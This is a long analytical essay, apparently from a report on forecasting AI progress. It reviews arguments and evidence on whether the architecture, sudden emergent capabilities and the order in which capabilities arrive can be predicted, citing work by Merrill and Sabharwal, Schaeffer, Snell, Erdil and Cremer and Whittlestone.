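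The claims not yet refuted by late 2026 are mostly about the physical world. LeCun said in October that predicting the next word works very well for coding and mathematics, according to the Chinese news report *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (IT之家, 2026). This is a change of emphasis from 2023. He added that nobody has built a robot that can do a task without training for it, or a car that can drive itself anywhere, though a teenager learns to drive in hours. LeCun has a stake in the answer, because he raised about $1 billion for a company that builds "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves, as Dina reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).

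Yann LeCun argues that text alone will never produce human-level AI, and IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) sets out the calculation he relies on. Thirty trillion tokens at three bytes each come to 90 terabytes, roughly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, which comes to 115 terabytes. The arithmetic is correct, but raw bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, since one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next. The leading developers also already train on images as well as text, so the claim could be true without limiting the systems they build.

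### A theorem about a single pass

Some limits on transformers are proven. Suppose five cups stand in a row, someone repeatedly swaps two of them, and the task is to give the final order. A transformer processes all its input tokens at once, layer by layer, and the number of layers is fixed. It therefore takes the same number of consecutive steps to produce its next token whether there were ten swaps or ten million.

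William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). They compared the transformer to a threshold circuit, a network of simple gates that can each report whether enough of their inputs are switched on. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. In outline, the proof runs as follows:

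1. Assume that the numbers inside the transformer have a limited number of digits, growing only with the logarithm of the input's length *n*.
2. A circuit of fixed depth can do arithmetic on such numbers. It can also add up *n* of them, which the attention mechanism requires.
3. A circuit of fixed depth can therefore do the work of one layer. A fixed number of layers makes the circuit deeper, but its depth still doesn't depend on *n*.

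So a transformer's single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. Tracking the cups is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹, which complexity theorists have long believed to be larger. If they are right, no transformer can track every possible series of swaps in one pass.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal let the transformer write intermediate steps before answering. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the number of consecutive computations is no longer fixed.

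| Intermediate tokens for an input of length *n* | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Slightly more |
| About *n* | Anything that needs only a fixed amount of memory, such as tracking the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The last two rows assume a slight generalisation of the standard design. In the cups example, the transformer writes down the order after every swap. If the order is ABCDE and the first and third cups change places, it writes CBADE. It then needs only that line to work out the next swap.

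The theorem about a single pass through the network was sound, but it doesn't cover the whole system people use, which can write notes to itself or run a program. A forecaster who used the theorem in 2023 to predict that chatbots would never follow long chains of logic would therefore have been wrong.

The theorem guarantees that a given model fails at some length, but even for a single pass, that length could be far beyond anything people need. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This gets through 1,000 swaps in about ten rounds, and large models have dozens of layers.

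The encouraging rows of the table need the same caution, because they show only that some setting of the network's weights solves the problem. Training may never find that setting. Deng and colleagues found that standard training left GPT-2 Small unable to multiply numbers of more than four digits, even though the same network could do much better with different weights.

### What developers can check cheaply

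A system's training has been a better guide to its next abilities than its architecture. Reinforcement learning depends on scoring each attempt. A computer can check a proof or run a program's tests in seconds, so developers can score millions of attempts at these tasks. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* points out that each attempt yields roughly one bit of learning, a success or a failure, so a model practising month-long projects would get one bit a month.

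Suppose a developer runs 10,000 attempts side by side. If each takes five minutes to finish and score, the developer gets 2.9 million results a day. If each is a sales campaign that takes 30 days to show its effect, the developer gets an average of 333 results a day, and the first ones arrive after a month.

This implies that AI will improve fastest where results are easy to check, a forecast that fits the evidence from 2026 well. Nearly all the feats that Genewein and colleagues list have some automatic test of success, including machine-checked proofs, faster ways to multiply matrices and patches for security flaws. METR's finding that models did worse on work calling for judgment fits too. Much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning, which suggests that practice with checkable answers contributed more to models' strength in coding and mathematics than the predictable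 sequences LeCun credits.

This partly supports Frey and Osborne's premise that computers do relatively well when the criteria for success are quantifiable and easy to evaluate. Erdil observes that clear specifications still matter, but now because they make reinforcement learning easier.

In his June 2025 essay, Patel used the same reasoning to doubt that AI agents would soon handle ordinary office software. He argued that an agent might work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, and that there was no internet-sized body of data on people using computers for it to learn from. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices by email.

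Forecasters can expect progress on tasks whose results are easy to check, but they can't infer from this how much progress there will be. People can also make more tasks checkable. *The Future of Employment* describes how the robotics firm Kiva Systems put barcode stickers on warehouse floors so that its robots could find their way. Developers can likewise write a scoring guide for essays and have another model apply it, though the results are less reliable. A list of tasks that are safe from automation because nobody can check them will therefore go out of date.

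### Learning on the job

Patel's main argument is that today's models lack the ability to keep learning after training. Developers freeze a model's weights once training ends. The model can use the information available during a session, but it loses whatever it picks up when the session ends, unless someone saves notes. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written instructions to the next, who has never touched the instrument. He argues that human workers are useful mainly because they build up context and learn from their failures.

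This argument from design leads to predictions about jobs. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, told Patel that even if AI progress stopped, companies could automate white-collar tasks within five years by collecting data on them. Patel thought that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear in that case, because AI could do many of the subtasks but firms would still need people who know the business. By this reasoning, AI should first replace people in jobs where a newcomer with good written instructions is nearly as useful as a veteran. Routine customer support is closer to that than managing a long-standing client.

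Ryan Greenblatt, replying to the essay, thought Patel had exaggerated the difference in kind between how people and AI systems learn. People probably learn at work by noticing what went well and adjusting, which is close to reinforcement learning. AI systems are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but both weaknesses were shrinking. Greenblatt also thought that in most useful work, something other than learning on the job was limiting the models. In software, they could not yet match a person given three hours, which is too short for learning on the job to matter much.

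Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. A co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* replied with the end of 2028, arguing that AI that automates coding would speed up the research needed. Patel expects very large effects once AI can learn this way, since copies of a model could pool what each had learned in a different job. Second Thoughts doubts that pooling would be simple, because a model trained by accounting work and one trained by therapy work would have changed in different ways, and both would have learned confidential information about their clients.

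In 2026, Genewein and colleagues still listed continual learning among the missing ingredients, and reported fairly broad agreement that the current approach can't reach human-level AGI without such additions. But they classed continual learning as an evolution of the current approach that many researchers are working on. So while the argument is a good guide to what present systems can't do in a job, it is weak evidence of how long those limits will last.

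### A design nobody has built

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, takes the argument from architecture furthest. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that superintelligence will come from a design that learns more like the human brain, rather than from language models. He thinks such a design could go from unimpressive to superhuman very quickly and with little computing power.

If he is right, most of the forecasts described so far would fail together, because time horizons, capability indexes and perplexity all describe one family of models. A new design would start below those models on every measure, with few people watching, and then overtake them. Estimates of who can afford to build powerful AI would also be wrong.

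One objection is that, with so much money at stake, someone would already have found such a design if it existed. *Foom and Doom 1* concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier. Its counterexamples include wheels on suitcases and a new shape of baseball bat introduced in 2025, which show that people can overlook a simple idea for decades. But luggage design did not have thousands of well-paid researchers competing to improve it, as AI does.

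Some evidence would support Byrnes even before such a system existed. A small system of a new kind might learn an unfamiliar skill from as few examples as a person needs, or language models might keep improving on checkable tasks while making no progress at learning on the job, despite heavy spending. Evidence against him would include ordinary language models that learn steadily over months of work, or that develop fruitful new concepts in fields where nobody can easily check the answers. Better coding agents would be weaker evidence against him. The *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* was prompted by the interviewer's surprise at how capable one had become, and its agenda still included "brainlike AGI" as a qualitatively different next generation.

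The view is hard to test because it predicts that little will be visible until late, so a quiet decade would be only weak evidence against it. Genewein and colleagues call predicting the effects of true paradigm shifts "near impossible", but say that this is no reason for forecasters to ignore them. Forecasters can give a new design its own small probability. If the chance of one arriving were 2% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance within a decade would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Forecasts based on language models would still be useful at that probability, but anyone quoting a ten-year trend should mention it.

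## Can the arrival of a particular capability be predicted?

As developers made language models larger, some skills seemed to appear without warning. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which smaller models did no better than guessing, but models above a certain size did much better. They called these abilities emergent.

One example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and its developers suspected that its design was the reason. Google later trained PaLM, which had the same basic design but used about eight times as much computation, and it did better than chance. Forecasters would have been wrong to expect larger models of this design to keep failing, whether they based that on GPT-3's lack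 of improvement with size or on its design.

The amount of training computation at which a skill appears also varies between families of models. Three-digit arithmetic appeared in GPT-3 at about 2 × 10²² training operations, but in Google's LaMDA at about 10²³. Wei and colleagues noted that better training data might lower such thresholds, so a threshold from one family is only a rough guide to the threshold in another.

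### All-or-nothing marking

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 reply by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must be right. If a model gets each step right with independent probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
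|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

A model that improves steadily when marked with partial credit stays near zero for a long time and then shoots up when marked all-or-nothing. Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model with a 0.001 chance of success on each question will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten, and researchers may conclude that it can't do the task at all.

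Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They saw the familiar jump when they marked whole answers right or wrong, but scores improved smoothly with model size when they marked the same answers by how many digits were wrong. When they used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance under all-or-nothing marking.

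They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities Wei had identified in these tasks appeared under one of two metrics, which measure whether the text matches exactly or whether the model ranks the right option first. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks use those two metrics. A more convincing test changed only the metric. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

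The choice of metric doesn't explain every case, and Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not deny that language models can have emergent abilities. The loss threshold that Du and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* remained on MMLU and a similar Chinese benchmark when they replaced accuracy with the Brier score or the probability of the right answer. Wei and colleagues had already called the choice of metric an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also occur on tasks where the model only has to choose a category.

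*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work, suggests a reasonable standard for claims of emergence. A claim is stronger if the jump in performance remains after researchers change the metric and the prompt and examine easy and hard questions separately. It is stronger still if they can find a change inside the model that explains the jump.

### Why a smooth improvement can still surprise people

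People often need the whole answer to be right. A customer-support agent that gets nine steps out of ten right may still send a refund to the wrong account. If its accuracy per step rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the share of ten-step requests it completes rises from about a third to nine in ten. A company that had rejected the agent might now buy it, so the jump in usefulness is real even where the underlying improvement is smooth. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes the same objection to the 2023 reply: in many practical settings, the measure people care about may itself be all-or-nothing.

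This leaves forecasters in a better position than the original finding did, because they can track the smooth measure and use it to predict the jump in usefulness. But they have to track it very precisely. Someone who predicts an accuracy of 0.95 per step, give or take 0.03, is predicting that the agent will complete between 43% and 82% of ten-step requests. Errors in real work also aren't independent, so raising the per-step accuracy to the tenth power is only a rough conversion.

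### Extending the curve for one benchmark

The most direct way to predict a model's score on a benchmark is to extrapolate the scaling law for that benchmark. A developer trains several models of increasing size with the same recipe, tests each one, and fits an S-shaped curve relating the score to the logarithm of training computation. The developer then extends the curve to predict a larger model's score.

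Extrapolating a task's scores can work very well once they have begun to rise. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's programming scores this way, and Snell and colleagues say the forecast spanned a 1,000-fold increase in computation. Before the rise begins, though, all the scores are at chance level, and they could start rising at any point. Even after that, many tasks improve irregularly. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

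Multiple-choice scores are especially hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the difficulty to changes in the probability that models give the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, with the rest spread over everything else it could have written. A larger model gives them 6% and 8%. The larger model gives the right answer three times the probability but chooses the wrong one.

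The researchers followed individual questions through five families of models. On ARC Challenge, a science benchmark, the probability a model assigned to the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of questions. When they compared the right answer only with the other listed options, the share fell to 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong reduced the share further, and using the Brier score instead didn't bring it back to its original level. A good forecast would therefore have to predict how the probability the model assigns to each wrong option will change, which the researchers think may be possible.

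### Using models that already exist

Most researchers can't afford to train a series of models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used 77 public models from 21 families instead. These families can't share one curve based on computation, because some developers get much more out of the same computation than others. The researchers got round this in three steps:

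1. They reduced each model's scores on standard benchmarks to three numbers, which roughly represented general ability, reasoning and programming. These accounted for about 97% of the variation between models.
2. They checked that, within a family, the numbers rose in a straight line with the logarithm of computation. They did, so the families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned computation into ability.
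3. They fitted an S-curve that predicted the score on a new task from the three numbers, using only weaker models, and tested it on stronger ones.

In the standard version of the test, the researchers fitted curves to 47 models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. The tasks included four that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The curves predicted where models would go from near-random to high scores, with much smaller errors than forecasts based on computation alone. The same method predicted how well GPT-4 would do on tests of AI agents when fitted only on models weaker than GPT-3.5. The researchers also published their curves in advance, and four months later the predictions held up well against 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, then one of the most capable open models.

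This is probably the best evidence that forecasters can predict some apparently sudden capabilities. However, the method needs a few models that already do slightly better than chance on the task. It also predicts a model's score on the task from its scores on standard benchmarks, and doesn't give a date. To predict what a model in 2028 will do, forecasters would first have to predict its benchmark scores, and any error in those would carry over.

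### Fine-tuning a weaker model

Snell and colleagues tackled the harder problem of predicting a capability when every available model is still at chance. Their method relies on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task. Fine-tuned models start to succeed at a task earlier than models that have only seen a few examples in the prompt, and the more examples they train on, the earlier they succeed. The method works backwards from this:

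1. Take saved copies of a small model from different points in its training, all of them at chance on the task.
2. Fine-tune each copy on different amounts of task data, from a few hundred examples upwards.
3. For each amount of data, find the pretraining loss at which scores begin to rise.
4. Fit a curve showing how this point moves as the amount of data shrinks.
5. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. The result is the loss at which an ordinary model should gain the capability.

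The researchers made predictions using copies of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked them against held-out 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four benchmarks, the prediction was within 0.1 nats of the truth (a nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms). This margin is wider than it sounds, because on the scaling curve for Meta's Llama 2, a model with about 325 billion parameters has a loss only 0.15 nats lower than one with 70 billion. But many of the errors were much smaller than 0.1 nats.

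They then removed the strongest of the small models to see how far ahead the method could still predict. The last column below converts the result into time, using Ho and colleagues' estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability about sixfold a year.

| Benchmark | How far ahead, in training computation | Approximate warning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 4.3 times | 10 months |
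| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times | 9 months |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times | 6 months |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times | 4 months |

The conversion is rough, and the warning would be shorter if developers were also spending more on computation, as they usually are. A few months might be enough for a company to prepare safeguards, but it is very little time for a government that needs to pass a law.

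By 2024, the best models could easily do all four tasks. For a harder test, the researchers used the Llama 2 models to predict how large a model in the series would have to be to begin solving APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. They predicted about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this, because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion. The researchers also warn that fine-tuning may reveal less about AI agents, which have to combine many skills.

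### Watching for a capability during training

Two papers from 2026 study when a skill appears within a single training run, whereas the methods described so far compare finished models or treat a model's loss as a measure of its size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies Pythia, a family of small open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. Each model size had ten versions with different random starting weights.

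One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. In the example they examined, the probability the model gave the right number stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. For most of the 143,000-step training run, these copies are 1,000 steps apart. All-or-nothing marking can't explain this jump, because a probability is a continuous measure. The timing was also partly random. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, but versions of the same size learned it at very different points, and some of the smallest never did.

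The jump came when the model learned where to direct its attention, for example to the earlier occurrence of the sequence. To check that this was the cause, the researchers inserted attention patterns from the version of the model saved just after the jump into the version saved just before it. The earlier version could then do most of what the later one could.

If large models behave the same way, a forecaster might predict the average arrival date over many training runs and still be far off for any particular one. This matters because a leading developer typically trains its largest model only once. But the biggest model in the study had 410 million parameters, less than a four-hundredth of GPT-3's size, and the tasks were elementary. All ten versions of the two largest sizes learned the sequence task, so chance may matter less as models grow, or it may affect harder skills instead. The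 researchers leave open whether their findings extend to larger models.

A capability that arrives at a random time can still be predicted if something else changes first. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 transformers identical except for their random starting points. The capability studied was induction, which means noticing that earlier text is repeating and copying what came next. Before a model can do this, part of it usually learns to attend to the token just before the current one. Howe treated this attention as a precursor and raised an alarm when it passed a fixed strength.

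The alarms went off in almost the same order as the models gained the capability, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 would mean identical orders. The typical alarm came 975 training steps before the capability, about 15% of the run. A rule based on the model's loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning, so it mostly detected the capability as it arrived. Howe then froze the rule and tested it on new models. Its 300-step intervals contained the moment the capability arrived in all 10 runs with a wider network and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

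Howe also tried to break the rule, and succeeded twice. In a language where attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, the alarm went off in all ten models that had no way of learning induction. Howe fixed this by also requiring early signs of the behaviour itself. The fixed gap of 975 steps failed when the training settings changed, and a proportional rule replaced it:

time of capability ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm

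Nobody has shown that this rule holds for large models. If it did hold for one that takes 90 days to train, an alarm on day 30 would mean that the capability was due around day 36. The developer would then have time to pause the run and prepare tests, but the alarm would not help forecast the next few years.

Howe's transformers were far smaller than leading models, with only two layers, and ran on a single consumer graphics card. The method also covers only one capability, whose precursor researchers already knew. Nobody knows the precursors of most of the capabilities that worry people, such as skill at cyberattacks. Checking for false alarms also requires training comparison models that can't learn the capability, which would be expensive at full size.

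### What small experiments can show

Lourie and colleagues (October 2026) are more optimistic about tiny models, but for a different purpose. Many researchers had concluded that scaling laws are unreliable in models with fewer than about 100 million parameters. The team found a clear law starting at 4 million, but only after tuning the training settings thoroughly. They saw no law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but when they tried 256, the law fitted to models of up to 34 million parameters accurately predicted the loss of one with 268 million.

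That is a factor of eight in size. Beyond that range, small differences in the sample of training runs led to very different predictions. The experiments are therefore better suited to comparing designs. The researchers used them to answer, with little compute, a question about the transformer's layout that had taken the field nearly three years to settle.

The main limitation of Lourie and colleagues' work for forecasting capabilities is that it predicts loss. They rely on evidence that models with the same loss have the same capabilities, which holds only if the training data stays the same. This lets a developer choose the better of two designs without knowing what either will be able to do. But developers change their data with almost every new model, so the result is little help to an outsider trying to predict what a new model will be able to do.

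### What pretraining leaves out

Nearly all these methods predict what a model can do after pretraining, or after fine-tuning on a single task. The systems people use have also gone through reinforcement learning, and can think for longer and use tools. Improving the supporting software, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the "harness", can give a system a new capability without any change to the model.

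The ten-step task shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability 0.9, and someone gives it a tool that catches every mistake and allows one more try. It then fails a step only if both tries fail, so its accuracy per step rises to 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, and its chance of completing the task rises from 0.35 to 0.90. A weaker model, with an accuracy of 0.5 per step, gains much less from the same tool: its chance rises from 0.001 to about 0.06. A forecaster who knew everything about the two models but nothing about the tool would expect both to fail more often than not. Real tools miss some mistakes, but software tests and proof checkers come fairly close to catching them all for certain kinds of work.

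Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, measured how much the later stages of training disturb a forecast. They used thousands of open models that had received further training after pretraining. For each level of pretraining computation, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed, as a guide to what good further training can achieve. They fitted a curve to the models from one period and tested it on models from the next three months.

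On four of six benchmarks, including tests of knowledge and general reasoning, the curve predicted the share of new models that would score below it to within about 2 percentage points. On competition mathematics, the best scores for a given amount of pretraining kept rising because developers were getting better at the later stages of training. After pretraining alone, models were already close to the limit on a knowledge test but far below it in mathematics and following instructions. Pretraining therefore predicts a model's knowledge fairly well and its reasoning much less well. Even the stable results are only modest evidence that capabilities can be predicted in advance, since the tests looked just one period ahead and stayed within the range of computation in the earlier data.

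Forecasters can sometimes account for the effect of a technique that already exists. Ruan and colleagues used weak models to accurately predict how much writing out reasoning before answering would help stronger models. But they couldn't account for later techniques. They published their curves in May 2024 and finished checking them on September 1, less than two weeks before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model.

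## Can the order in which capabilities arrive be predicted?

A forecaster can get every date wrong and still get the order right. Suppose someone predicts that AI will transcribe speech well in 2025, write good school essays in 2030 and wire a house in 2045, and the true dates turn out to be 2022, 2023 and 2035. Every date is off by at least three years, but the order is correct. Conversely, if two capabilities arrive a year apart, a forecaster can miss each date by only a year and still put them in the wrong order.

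A simple way to score a predicted ranking of capabilities is to calculate the share of pairs it puts in the right order. Ten capabilities form 45 pairs, and random guessing gets about half of them right. If all of AI improves faster than expected, every capability arrives earlier but the score stays the same. The order is often enough for deciding what to prepare for first, and someone who needs only the order can ignore the overall speed of progress and focus on which tasks are harder for AI.

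### Moravec's paradox

The best-known theory of the order in which capabilities arrive comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have had a very long time to become good at perception and movement, whereas abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. On this view, people find reasoning hard because they are new to it, and it may be fairly easy for a machine.

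Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, adds that evolution greatly improves a skill only if the skill is both old and valuable for survival and reproduction. Erdil uses this to explain why computers exchange information far faster than people do, even though basic communication is old. Communicating well is of little use to an animal if the rest of its species communicates badly.

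Erdil also argues that evolution must have improved the way the brain learns, because the human genome is too small to contain what an adult brain has learned. A brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take up 100 terabytes at one byte each, while the genome's roughly 3 billion base pairs take up less than a gigabyte. AI developers are therefore competing with superb learning algorithms for sight and movement, but only mediocre ones for algebra. They can also make up for a worse algorithm with more training data.

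As a rough test, if the best people are far better at something than the typical person with the same training, evolution probably hasn't optimised it much, and AI should learn it relatively early. Nearly everyone can cross a crowded room, but researchers differ enormously in how much good mathematics they produce. In December 2024 Erdil used this reasoning to predict early automation for the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, novels, music and digital art, and large parts of senior management. Erdil predicted that the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would be automated later. Teachers and pharmacists often work in person too, but Erdil did not put them in the late group because their work requires less dexterity.

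AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has tested the paradox, and that it may only reflect which tasks researchers talk about. Nobody discusses tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and few serious researchers work on tasks that seem hopeless for both, such as predicting stock prices. If 100 tasks were split evenly into those easy for both people and AI, hard for both, easy only for people and easy only for AI, a task's difficulty for people would not predict its difficulty for AI. But if researchers ignored the 50 tasks that were easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task that was easy for people would be hard for AI, and the paradox would appear to hold.

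The possibility of a selection effect is a good objection to the slogan that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI, but a weaker one to Erdil's forecast, which ranks jobs that people already do. A selection effect could make AI's current abilities look paradoxical, but it doesn't show whether AI will replace programmers before plumbers.

The essay also doubts that reasoning is a separate skill. Symbolic reasoning programs of the kind Moravec admired did well in closed settings with fixed rules and failed outside them, where they needed common sense. The essay suggests that AI may be slow to master legal reasoning because nobody can give it quick, accurate feedback on millions of legal arguments.

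If so, ease of checking explains the order better than evolution does. Both theories predict early progress in mathematics and late progress in plumbing, so those cases can't be used to choose between them. Object recognition is a better test, because it is an ancient skill but developers can easily check it against labelled photographs. It improved dramatically around 2012 and 2013, years before AI could write a decent essay. Work that calls for judgement is recent in evolution but hard to check, and models were weaker at it in METR's tests of November 2026. Both cases favour the checking theory. Erdil's version of the evolutionary theory can also explain them, since it includes the supply of training data, but then data explains at least as much of the order as evolution does.

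### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

Erdil says capabilities can be forecast either by extrapolating from what AI can do and how fast it has been improving, or by estimating a task's intrinsic difficulty from what we know about the brain, the available training data and how hard results are to check. He thinks extrapolation is often better for tasks AI can already do to some extent, but that the second method should work better for tasks it can't do at all, because there is no trend to extend. Benchmark scores rarely rise in straight lines, so a linear forecast for a robot that scores near zero on a test this year and slightly more next year could misleadingly suggest that success is centuries away.

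Forecasters who extrapolate can also leave a capability off their list. In 2016 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng published a table in *Harvard Business Review* of what AI could and couldn't do. Erdil points out that it omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics. Someone who ranked only the table's entries would have missed most of what made AI important over the next ten years.

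That omission was avoidable, even in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey from that year in which researchers estimated when AI would write simple Python programs, answer factual questions and prove publishable theorems. The survey listed things people can do, whereas Ng had listed things AI was doing or failing to do at the time.

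For his second method, Erdil uses the brain as proof that certain resources are enough for any mental task people can do:

- **Computation:** about 10¹⁵ calculations a second to run a system and 10²⁴ to train one, the same figures as in one of Cotra's lowest anchors.
- **Algorithm:** a learning algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes, which an evolutionary search could find with far fewer than 10⁴⁵ calculations.
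- **Data:** as much as a person takes in over a lifetime.

In 2025 Erdil thought that, for most tasks, developers could already meet all of these conditions except the one about the algorithm. To estimate when they would meet it, he assumed that the computation needed to find the algorithm was equally likely to fall in any tenfold step between what developers had already used and 10⁴⁵ calculations. If they had used 10³⁰, there are 15 such steps. Erdil expected the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which is three steps, so the chance of finding the algorithm by then is 3/15, or 20%. Starting from 10²⁶, the low end of his range, gives 3/19, or 16%. He halved the 20% to 10% to allow for errors in the model, but argued that the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 was significantly higher, because developers can make a worse algorithm work by using more computation to train and run it.

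These bounds are nearly the same for every task, so they give a date but no order. Erdil gets the order by combining them with Moravec's paradox, arguing that AI should reach human level first on tasks where it has the biggest advantage in data and the smallest disadvantage in algorithms. He therefore disagreed with a well-known 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, which treated a need for scientific skills as a sign that a task would be hard for language models to automate. Erdil thought scientific reasoning would be automated relatively early, because people had not evolved especially efficient algorithms for it.

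The forecast has done well for mathematics, but it deserves only moderate credit because reasoning models were already improving quickly at mathematics by March 2025, and extrapolation would have led to the same prediction. Scientific reasoning in general is a harder test of the theory, and AI's best results so far are mostly in areas where a computer can check them.

### Mapping what depends on what

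Another way to predict order is to look for capabilities that others depend on. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, call these capabilities "canaries", after the birds that warned miners of bad air. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask experts which milestones lie between today's AI and some important event. The questions should match what the experts know first-hand, so a machine-learning researcher describes the limits of current methods and a psychologist describes human abilities that machines lack.
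2. Bring experts together to draw a map of the milestones. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows progress on B.
3. Watch the milestones with many outgoing arrows, and any that block the only route to something important.

They tried this on AI that performs as well as an average adult on the main mental abilities needed for economic work. An earlier set of interviews had asked 25 experts, from fields including computer science and neuroscience, what stood in the way. The map suggested three canaries:

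| Candidate | What it means | What it should help unlock |
|---|---|---|
| Variable-binding | Forming abstract, separate representations of things and attaching reusable symbols to them | Grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation, flexible memory |
| Flexible memory | Storing knowledge in a form that the system can retrieve and update | Continual learning, learning from changing data, reinterpreting old data |
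| Positing unobservables | Using concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention | Reasoning about causes |

The milestones came from the interviews, but Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves, without the group discussion their method calls for. They call the map "far from definitive". It is best read as a demonstration of the method, with some hypotheses to test against later events.

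Even a correct map would leave much of the order open. Variable-binding should come before grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory, but those four could then arrive in any of 24 orders.

It is hard to tell whether models had to learn variable-binding before they could do mathematics. Developers trained transformers on text and then on problems with checkable answers, and the models became good at proofs without anyone first announcing a system that could bind variables. The dependency may still be real, since a model that introduces a symbol on the first page of a proof and uses it correctly on the tenth is binding a variable in some sense. But if the best evidence of variable-binding is success at mathematics itself, variable-binding cannot serve as a canary for mathematics. It would have needed a separate test that models could pass before they could prove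 theorems.

Progress on flexible memory is easier to track, and it has been slow. In January 2025, *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* reported no obvious progress on long-term memory and suggested that rapid progress towards AGI would probably require a breakthrough in continuous learning. GPT-5 still scored zero on long-term memory storage later that year, and continual learning was still missing in 2026.

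So far this fits the arrow from memory to continual learning, although the absence of both capabilities doesn't show that one depends on the other. Another arrow looks doubtful. Cremer and Whittlestone expected AI to need flexible memory for tasks with long delays between actions and rewards, yet agents now complete software tasks that take people many hours. These agents can keep notes and reread them, which may be a crude form of flexible memory or a way of doing without it. Researchers can't use a map to settle such questions unless its makers specify whether A is necessary for B or merely helpful.

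Cremer and Whittlestone also recognise that a canary might unlock other capabilities almost at once, leaving no time to prepare. They suggest that future maps include estimates of the delay between a canary and the capabilities it unlocks. This would make the maps more useful but bring back the problem of predicting dates.

### How well did researchers rank the milestones?

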